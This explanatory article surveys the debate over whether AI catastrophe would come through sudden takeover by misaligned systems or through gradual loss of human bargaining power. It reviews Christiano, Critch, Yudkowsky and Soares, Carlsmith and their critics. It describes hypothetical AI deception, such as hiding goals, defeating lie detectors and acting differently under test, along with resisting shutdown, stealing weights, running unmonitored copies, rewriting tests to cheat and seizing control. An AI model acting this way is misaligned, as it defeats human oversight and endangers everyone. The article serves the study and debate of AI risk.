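# Sudden AI takeover or gradual loss of human bargaining power: the dispute over how AI could cause catastrophe

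## Two ways people could lose control to AI

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. Some think that AI systems with the wrong goals will take control from humanity, probably quickly and irreversibly. Others think that people will lose control without any takeover, as companies and governments replace them with AI, one job and one decision at a time, until they can no longer influence what happens to them. The two camps disagree about which danger is more likely and whether preventing one would also prevent the other. Other writers accept that power may pass slowly to AI but deny that this would be a disaster.

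In broad outline, the sudden scenario begins with a company training a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Training has left the system with aims that its developers did not intend, but it behaves well in every test because good behaviour gets it released. Its owners give it access to money, computers and other AI systems. Once it has enough of these to survive an attempted shutdown, it stops cooperating. Accounts differ on what follows. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes one of the more lurid accounts, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which an AI system silently infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then triggers them.

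In the slow scenario, people lose control gradually rather than on a single day, and the AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask throughout. Firms buy AI that manages, designs and negotiates better than their staff, and firms that keep human staff lose business to those that don't. Wages shrink as a share of national income, and governments start to depend on taxes on AI companies. Strikes no longer stop production. Elections still take place, but ministers rely on AI advice they cannot check, and a state that does not need its citizens' work, taxes or military service has little to lose by ignoring them.

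### Active and passive loss of control

The takeover argument is that AI systems with the wrong goals will seize control from people. The bargaining-power argument is that people will lose influence because AI makes their work, taxes and military service unnecessary. Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to get better terms because the other side loses something if you stop cooperating. Train drivers have it because trains stop when they strike.

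The takeover argument depends on AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The bargaining-power argument works just as well with instruction-following AI, which reliably does what its developer or user wants, whatever the effect on everyone else, since an employer who wants cheaper labour will get it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that a large group of experts writes for governments, provides commonly cited definitions. It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. People lose control when one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The loss is active if the systems work against control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making it difficult to shut them down. It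 is passive if people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them in any meaningful way. This can happen because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust the systems and have no duty to check. A company or government may also delegate more than it wants to in order to keep up with a rival.

Active loss of control usually involves misalignment, but it does not have to. Someone could deliberately instruct a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later orders.

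Researchers have studied passive loss of control much less than the active kind. The 2025 edition says that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers only active scenarios in its section on loss of control and refers readers to a section on personal autonomy for passive ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which grades 19 empirical studies, also leaves out passive loss of control. Evidence for passive scenarios may therefore be limited because few researchers have looked for it.

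How fast people lose control is separate from whether the loss is active or passive. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which happen suddenly, from "accumulative" ones, which build up. Active loss of control could also be gradual, since a misaligned system could gather influence quietly for years, although people often imagine active loss as sudden and passive loss as gradual.

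Passive loss of control also differs from loss of bargaining power. A handful of owners could supervise their AI systems closely and correct every mistake, and so keep control in the technical sense, while everyone else loses the leverage that made those owners take them into account. Everyone else would then be disempowered, meaning that they would lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. This is called gradual disempowerment if it happens through many small replacements of people by AI, with no coordinated seizure of power.

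None of these terms implies catastrophe. The 2025 edition of the safety report makes a comparison with computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing. It adds that researchers have described only in broad terms how either kind of lost control could lead to catastrophe.

### The word "doomer"

According to TechTarget, a technology news site, people use "doomer" for an especially extreme subset of those who worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin on a similar scale. The word is more often an insult than a self-description. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer, separates three meanings. In the mildest sense, a doomer thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, a view that many researchers and heads of AI companies share. In a stronger sense, a doomer thinks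 extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the third sense, a doomer thinks there is no point in trying, but hardly anyone holds this view.

Used as an insult, "doomer" tends to blur these meanings. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political funding groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump had labelled the whole AI safety community "doomers". *Some reasons to not say doomer* raises a different objection, that the label treats a conclusion someone has drawn from the evidence, and might revise, as an identity. The label can also attribute to people forecasts they never made. Some of the doomers in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* complain that critics mock them for expecting human-level AI any day now, which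 they say was never essential to their case.

Here "doomer" only identifies people who accept the takeover argument and think the outcome likely. It implies nothing about whether they are right.

### How the two arguments came apart

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about losing control of machines in the early days of computing. The present dispute draws heavily on *What failure looks like*, a short online essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). It described two failures, one slow and one abrupt, and rejected the stock image of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

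The slow failure starts because machine learning relies on trial and error, which works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Measuring whether a message persuades Bob to vote for Alice is much easier than measuring whether he has learned what he needed to know to decide well. As AI improves, society becomes far better at achieving measurable goals, and it uses them as stand-ins for what people really want. Companies pursue profit as a stand-in for value to customers, and end up manipulating customers. Police forces pursue low complaint numbers as a stand-in for safety, and end up suppressing complaints. For a time, people notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and require automated trial and error, which again favors what is easy to measure.

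Christiano did not expect a moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily. In the essay, he called this "going out with a whimper".

The abrupt failure, the "bang", begins in training, which searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because that is how a system in training gains influence. Christiano did not know how often such systems would appear, and saw reasons both ways. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training proceeds by small changes, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to improve a system's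 score. If training did produce influence-seekers, they would be useful and look harmless for as long as they depended on human institutions. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster would set off a cascade of failures, and the systems would have no further reason to cooperate. There might be no visible destruction, and generals might give an order to an automated army and find that nothing happened.

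In this account, the slow failure prepares the way for the abrupt one, since a society that already runs on machinery it does not understand cannot recover when the machinery fails all at once. Very fast progress would bring the scenario closer to the stock image, with the trouble unfolding inside one laboratory. The essay relies on reasoning, not experiments, and Christiano concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is unlikely. In both cases, the essay assumes that researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. Later writers on the slow danger dropped that assumption, which led to much of the present disagreement.

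In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch traces catastrophe to competition among automated companies rather than to any individual AI system. In his central story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that do not adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that moves too fast for any human-run bank or regulator to follow. Goods become very cheap, so no customer has an injury to sue over, and competition law built around consumer welfare provides no grounds to intervene. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The web uses up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

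Critch then retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers or banks automating instead of falling behind, and the ending stays the same. The process is "robust" because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and "agent-agnostic" because it does not matter who carries out which step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant has both properties, since the group still arrives if one friend stops to look in a shop window or a different one takes the lead. If competition between companies works like this, aligning one AI system or closing one company would not be enough, and the remedy would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

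How persuasive the story is depends on whether competition is that hard to divert. Critch cites policy research in which industries sometimes compete to be safer, which suggests that the difficulty varies. The story also moves quickly from cheap goods for everyone to companies that no longer need human customers, and much of the later debate is about whether that shift would happen.

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the slow danger its current name in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that even steady improvement in AI, without any coordinated power-seeking by machines, could permanently disempower humanity. That September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the takeover argument for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had listed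 gradual change in the economy, culture and government among the ways people could lose control.

Mainstream news followed in October, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. A day later, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) retold the story on the website Futurism, with examples such as students who let chatbots do their homework and hikers stranded by an AI-planned route. These cases of personal dependence on AI may be worrying, but someone can rely on a chatbot for everything and still have a vote and a job that an employer needs done.

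### Four groups of critics

Doomers have several kinds of critics, who often appear together in news coverage but agree on little. They disagree most about who would end up holding power.

Kulveit and colleagues think no human would be in control. They regard the gradual loss of human bargaining power as an existential risk in its own right, so they disagree with doomers about the mechanism, not the size of the danger.

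A different fear is power concentration, in which a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Here the danger comes from the people directing the AI, which does what they tell it to. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the economic debate has often focused on this possibility, but they doubt that the group could stay in control, because AI labour would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for them to oversee. Someone who fears a small ruling group will want to know who owns the AI, but someone who fears that even the owners will lose control has to consider more than ownership.

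Political-economy critics look at the power that technology companies already have. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. The writer Paris Marx has dismissed that story as science fiction that serves to exaggerate what the companies' products can do. Wennerberg recalls asking at a talk by Marx why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres have so little to do with each other, and says the audience laughed.

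This criticism is mainly about motives, and a story that benefits a company can still be true. The companies' motives are also more mixed than the criticism implies, since OpenAI and Meta back groups that use "doomer" as an insult. The critics have a stronger case when they point to the power companies hold today. The 2025 safety report found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67% of the world's cloud computing services, on which much AI development depends.

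Finally, some people expect control to pass gradually to AI and think the change could be peaceful and good. The mildest version of this view is that people could live well as a minor party in a world that AI systems mostly run. The most radical proponents welcome humanity's replacement by AI. The *International AI Safety Report* quotes an unnamed founding figure of modern machine learning who accepts that AI might displace humanity and says "we should not resist succession". People with these views can agree with Kulveit and colleagues about nearly every step of the process and still not call it a catastrophe.

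Many people hold both of the main fears. The essay *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* puts them in order, saying that humanity has to survive a first phase and then find a way to keep control in a second, when AI is better than people at essentially everything. The essay says a future outside human control could still be good, but that this would be very hard to bring about, especially if the loss of control is unintentional.

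David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors and a former team leader at the AI company Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that the probability of "doom" by 2100 was 70–80%, much higher than many doomers' estimates, and that solving alignment would not remove the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The two estimates don't conflict, because Duvenaud's covers a far longer period and includes the destruction of much of what humanity values, which people could live through. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, depending on who is speaking.

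## The argument that misaligned AI would seize control

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most forceful version of the takeover argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Soares made the slightly weaker claim that this is the most likely outcome. Neither thinks disaster is inevitable, since people could decide not to build a superintelligence.

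The argument has six steps: (1) companies build a superintelligence; (2) it pursues long-term goals; (3) these are not the goals its developers meant to give it; (4) almost any goal gives it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from shutting it down; (5) it hides its aims until people can no longer stop it; and (6) people lose control permanently.

### Building a superintelligence with goals of its own

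Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence eventually but do not predict a date. They expect it because AI companies are openly trying to build it and stand to profit, and because AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up. They also see nothing in physics that would keep silicon below the level of the human brain. A worldwide ban or a technical ceiling would prevent superintelligence, and companies might also end up with something narrower. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, guesses that current projects will produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects but far from superintelligent in general.

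Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something when it behaves as though it does. The online *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* define this as reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. In this sense, a chess engine that protects its queen and sets traps wants to win, whether or not it feels anything. Training for success on hard tasks should produce more of this behaviour, because a system that keeps working towards a target despite obstacles succeeds more often. Another page of the online resources, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, cites a computer-security exercise in which an OpenAI model showed this persistence, although OpenAI had trained it to solve general puzzles and not to hack.

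MIRI goes further and holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-directed behaviour. If so, anyone who accepts that superintelligence is coming must also accept that it will have goals. But a system could be very good at working out which action would cure the most patients without taking any steps to cure them. Many people who are not worried about a takeover imagine this kind of AI, a much better chatbot that answers a question and stops. The reviewer in The Argument thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this point.

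In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) also took seriously the possibility that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work, with no single system that plans and understands its strategic position. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replies that a general question-answering machine is also a kind of agent, and that chatbots are becoming more agentic. Companies want AI employees that can work unsupervised, so they are unlikely to stop at a machine that only answers questions, even if one is possible. The link between capability and agency is therefore stronger as a forecast about what companies will build than as a claim about all possible minds.

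### Why training might give it the wrong goals

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have the wrong goals mainly because it is "grown, not crafted". Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can read what each line does. To make a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive mathematical structure. A fairly simple algorithm then adjusts the weights for months while it processes trillions of words. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, but nobody can predict that behaviour by looking at them. Soares said in a talk at Harvard that "AI behaves like an organism" (The Tech, 2026). He and Yudkowsky compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its character.

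Being able to read an AI's motives from its weights matters because training may not produce the right ones. Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can lead to the same behaviour. In one example, an AI has learned to paint a barn red. It may have come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and each of these would get the barn painted. The owner would find out which motive it had only when the AI could get what it wanted in some other way.

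The book's main analogy is with evolution. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger, lust and a taste for status, so they now use contraception and eat ice cream. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells the book's story about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and forces them to chat. In the second, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills the people. In the third, it prefers strings of nonsense that trigger its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids trigger the human reward system. The authors call the first version a toy example and expect reality to be stranger than all three.

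Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, inspect the results and devise new tests. The reviewer in The Argument adds that training does make some behaviour reliable, since a chatbot always answers "four" when asked for two plus two. After finishing the book, the reviewer was still unsure whether training could make values reliable too. Harms agrees that having intelligent designers helps, but doubts that they can prepare an AI for technologies that do not exist yet. Human instincts stopped serving reproduction partly because our ancestors had never encountered condoms. Training on human approval also teaches an AI to tell people what they want to hear. Harms writes that an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery.

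This step in the argument would fail if developers could check an AI's goals directly, or had good reason to think that safe behaviour in weaker systems would carry over to stronger ones. Behavioural tests alone have become less reassuring. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

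Kraus places most hope in using AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would be too clever to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. This answer is decisive only if there is no stage at which AI is both clever enough to help and safe to use. That is a strong claim about systems nobody has built, and Kraus finds such a stage hard to rule out.

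### Why almost any goal could lead to power-seeking

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that liked bright colours would be more dangerous than a person who does. Their reason is what philosophers call instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. For example, someone who hopes to build a cathedral and someone who hopes to retire early can both use money.

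*Instrumental Convergence*, from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to superintelligence. If an AI's preferences have no natural limit, more resources will always satisfy them better. It has reason to survive even without an instinct for self-preservation, because its goals will probably go unachieved if someone switches it off. It also has reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence that would compete with it for resources. Even if it hated no one, people could die because it had a use for the oxygen in the atmosphere or because its machinery gave off too much heat.

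Greater intelligence would not necessarily give an AI better goals. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not convince it that it should win, or relieve poverty instead.

The weak point is the step from finding power useful to seeking enough of it to disempower everyone. Most people would like more money, but very few try to take over the world, because their aims are modest and the attempt would be dangerous. An AI with a short task would likewise have little use for vast resources. In their philosophical review *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) accordingly describe the argument as holding under certain assumptions. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power-seeking. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher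 David Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems, including a theorem that Soares helped to write.

Harms accepts that an unambitious AI may be possible and does research on how to build one, but sees two reasons why companies may not get one by default. In most training tasks, a system that runs out of time or computing power is more likely to fail, so training may reward it for holding on to both. Companies also want agents that are as effective as possible, and Harms expects effective agents to become ambitious. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

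### Hiding the goals and winning the conflict

Like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's essay, a misaligned AI has reason to behave well while people can still retrain or delete it. In the book, Mink tells its makers that it wants to have good chats with people, and tries to defeat their lie detectors. It may not even know that it is lying, just as someone who has never heard of opioids can sincerely say they want only ordinary pleasures.

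Carlsmith considers this kind of deception possible but thinks it requires fairly specific conditions. The system has to care about what happens after its release, expect to gain enough from the deception, and avoid detection by people who are looking for it. Kraus suggests using cheap language models to read an AI's memory, outputs and messages for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people may see a problem and still be unable to fix it.

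Yudkowsky and Soares's own account also contains a reason to expect some warning. The page on instrumental convergence describes the threat of a rival superintelligence as so urgent that it might force a young AI to act too early. A failed attempt to seize control would show everyone what the AI was trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think people would use the warning well, because humanity responds badly to shocks, but Kraus points out that establishing this would take another book.

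Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's chances in a conflict with a superintelligence to those of a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army. It could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology that nobody had anticipated. The reviewer in The Argument finds this the most convincing part of the book and compares it to being a parent. Small children cannot fool an adult for long because they do not know what will give them away, such as superglue on their hands.

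The book illustrates the point with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth in power plants. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Sable succeeds partly because the company that built it does no real safety testing, and better security at the company or the biology laboratories would have made each step harder. Even a superintelligence might need a long time to invent new weapons if it had to run experiments first. It might also meet resistance from billions of other AI agents, although Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could keep those agents on their side.

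People would also have to lose permanently, and Carlsmith considers a few ways they might not. They might share power with an AI they could no longer remove, for instance because it had made too many copies of itself. But Carlsmith calls this situation dire and doubts it would be stable, since the AI would still have reason to gain more power.

### What the book argues and what it assumes

The Argument's reviewer separates the premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length from those they mostly take for granted. There are three explicit premises:

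- A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- All existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed.

The reviewer accepts the first, is unsure about the second, and thinks the book does not prove the third.

The two implicit premises are that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs before acting. The reviewer complains that readers have to reconstruct half the argument for themselves, but does not call either premise false.

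The premise about waiting is a judgement about what to do, so someone could accept all six links and still reject it, or accept it without accepting all six. Yudkowsky argues that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, you ground it first and call in the engineers afterwards. This reasoning would still be persuasive if the chance of a crash were far below one half, so the case for stopping does not require anything like the confidence expressed in the book's title.

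### Turning the links into a probability

Carlsmith's report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems can also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of six conditions would be met by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were met, and combined the estimates into an overall probability.

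| Condition | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| Some released systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
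| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate conditions.

Both 40% estimates reflect Carlsmith's expectation that people would notice problems and respond to them. He thought ordinary testing would reveal many misaligned systems before release, and that a trillion dollars in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, was still very far from humans losing control.

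If both of these numbers are 80% and the others stay the same, the total rises to about 21%, and if both are 20%, it falls to 1.3%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for all the conditions gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Anyone who now treats the first two conditions as certain gets about 10% from the other four. Multiplying separate estimates makes it easy to see which conditions two people disagree about, but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

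In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. One reason is that, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, Carlsmith's catastrophe requires all six conditions, while Soares thinks any one of several conditions would be enough. On Soares's view, many things must go right for humanity to survive. If survival depended on five things that each had an 80% chance, its probability would be only 33%.

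Yudkowsky has a name for the more general mistake, the "multiple stage fallacy". The multiplication itself is valid, since for any three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can mislead because of the numbers people choose. When they estimate a later stage, they may not really imagine a world in which the earlier stages have already happened. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to give every stage a middling probability, so adding stages makes any event look unlikely. Harms shows that a similar calculation can make an event look likely, since a 1% risk of extinction in each of the next hundred years adds up to a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

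Yudkowsky and Soares also have a more specific reason to reject separate, uncertain steps, because they think some of the steps follow from others. If solving long problems amounts to pursuing goals, and pursuing goals gives an AI reasons to seek power, then a sceptic should not lower the probability again at each step. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene. Even if those steps are linked, whether developers can shape an AI's goals and whether people would catch it in time remain separate questions.

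The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The estimate is the product of five probabilities, each assuming the earlier stages have happened: a 90% chance that someone builds AI capable of seizing power, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that people do not catch it and shut it down, and an 80% chance that it could defeat humanity. Harms objects that the two alignment stages count some of the same evidence twice, since both rely on reinforcement learning and on reading the AI's written reasoning. If the better methods added nothing once ordinary training had failed, the estimate would rise to 8.6%. Harms also argues that the stages largely leave out the possibility that people are outcompeted and gradually disempowered without a takeover.

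These estimates are closer than they look, because they cover different scenarios. Carlsmith's covers only the period up to 2070, while the 2.6% estimate has no time limit. The possibility of a global ban also lowers the 2.6% estimate, whereas MIRI's 90% applies only if governments do not step in. The blogger still considers 2.6% an insane level of risk and thinks the world should be doing much more about it.

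### Which links depend on sudden progress

Critics often attack the idea that AI could become superintelligent almost overnight, as though the rest of the argument depended on it. The reviewer in The Argument calls this idea the weakest part of the book. But Harms says the core argument does not rely on it, and Carlsmith does not treat it as essential either.

The part of the argument about goals does not depend on fast AI progress. A superintelligence that took thirty years to develop could still have long-term goals that nobody intended, and it would have the same reasons to seek power. Slow progress would matter more for whether people noticed and corrected the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that methods that work on AI weak enough to study safely may fail on the first AI strong enough to kill everyone, much as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive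 near Mars. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp divide between weaker and stronger AI. If AI improves in small steps, each generation could help make the next one safer.

Carlsmith agrees that rapid progress would make problems harder to correct. People would have less time to learn from failures, there would be more general upheaval, and a lead of a few months could give an AI system or its owner a much larger advantage. But slow progress would not guarantee safety. A patient AI could behave well for years while people came to depend on it. Safer methods might also cost more, and careful developers would then fall behind careless ones even if everyone could see the danger growing. A slow takeover therefore requires long-lasting deception or a long failure to act, while a sudden one requires much less of either.

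The claim that depends most on the speed of AI progress is that it makes no sense to wait. If a laboratory could unexpectedly reach superintelligence overnight, anyone who waited for proof of the danger would get it too late. Slower progress might give governments time to see more evidence before deciding whether to stop development.

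## Criticism of the assumptions about speed and a single dominant system

People who expect humanity to get only one chance with superintelligence usually assume AI will improve faster than society can react. Many also assume a single system will gain a decisive lead, so large that the rest of the world combined could not stop it. Gradualist critics, who expect AI to improve in steps that people can learn from, dispute both assumptions. Since November 2026 they have had to answer new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

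### How AI could speed up its own development

The idea of a sudden jump goes back to I. J. Good. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his 1965 argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. AI improving AI is now usually called recursive self-improvement, and a rapid rise from below human ability to far above it is called a fast takeoff.

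A feedback loop of this kind explodes only if research speeds up more quickly than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first big improvement takes a year and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each improvement also needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and the whole series fits into four years unless something else slows it down. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though the research keeps getting faster.

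*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The second stage could be weak, because researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. Ten times as many ideas are not much use if researchers only have enough chips to test one in ten. Some methods may also work only in larger models than anyone has trained, in which case progress would have to wait for bigger data centres.

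Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much these limits absorb. Cotra treats an AI system's capability as the product of the computing power that goes into training it and the efficiency of the training methods. If each had contributed half of past growth, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since the supply of chips would still be growing at its old rate. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes two to three times. Better methods in turn require both research work and computing power for experiments, and in Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

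rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed amount of computing power, improving methods three times as fast therefore takes nine times as much work. Doubling the overall pace of progress would take four to nine times as much work. After a few months this might rise to ten times, because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, AI has already multiplied researchers' output many times over, but limited computing power and harder problems have offset most of the gain.

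### The gap between invention and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after a technology is invented. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects but object to treating it as something like a separate species. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to use them are different steps, and each can happen only so fast. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their factories, which took decades. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI even more slowly, because someone has to show that it works reliably.

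*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) later explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but denied that anything a company achieved in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. This condition makes the view easier to defend but less reassuring, because many doomers expect a discontinuity.

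Narayanan still thinks it unlikely that automating research tasks will be enough to cause one. Commenting on a chart of how much research work Anthropic has automated, Narayanan pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI to take over the tasks people can specify, while people do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. This would slow research and give people regular opportunities to notice problems. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could remove those opportunities, and Narayanan suggests regulating it directly.

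Slow adoption of AI is a better objection to the claim that people could rapidly lose bargaining power than to the claim that AI could take over. Train drivers keep their leverage until railways run without them, however capable the newest AI is. A takeover could begin inside an AI company, whose staff use new models first, without waiting for hospitals or ministries to change their procedures. But the AI might still need factories, robots or weapons, and slow adoption would give it access to fewer of them.

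### Collier's review and the reply

The best-known gradualist criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares is Collier's *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in Asterisk magazine. Collier says their book depends on a fast takeoff but barely defends the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier thinks this makes sense only if today's AI is too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it, and that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Collier adds that AI has improved fairly predictably. Yudkowsky once expected it to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it spent years there.

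Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). In the book's story about Sable, an intelligence explosion happens only after Sable already controls the planet. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares planned it that way to show that their argument did not need one. Their argument does not need a single dominant system either, since the book mentions that thousands of superhuman AIs might wait for the right day to act together. Continuous progress can also be fast. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* extends existing trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion.

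Harms argues that people would get only one chance with superintelligence, and compares it to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers could draw on their extensive knowledge of spacecraft, but they would still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because a failure would kill everyone. Likewise, people may learn a lot from failures with weaker AI but never get to practise on a system that could defeat them.

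In a comment on the reply, Collier conceded that parts of the review were worded too strongly, but maintained that the book's argument depends on a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. Sable, for example, thinks for one night and then wants to escape and knows how. Another commenter answered that Sable only does more of what existing models already do, such as rewriting tests to cheat at coding. Collier asked why, in that case, the lessons of those earlier failures would not help contain Sable.

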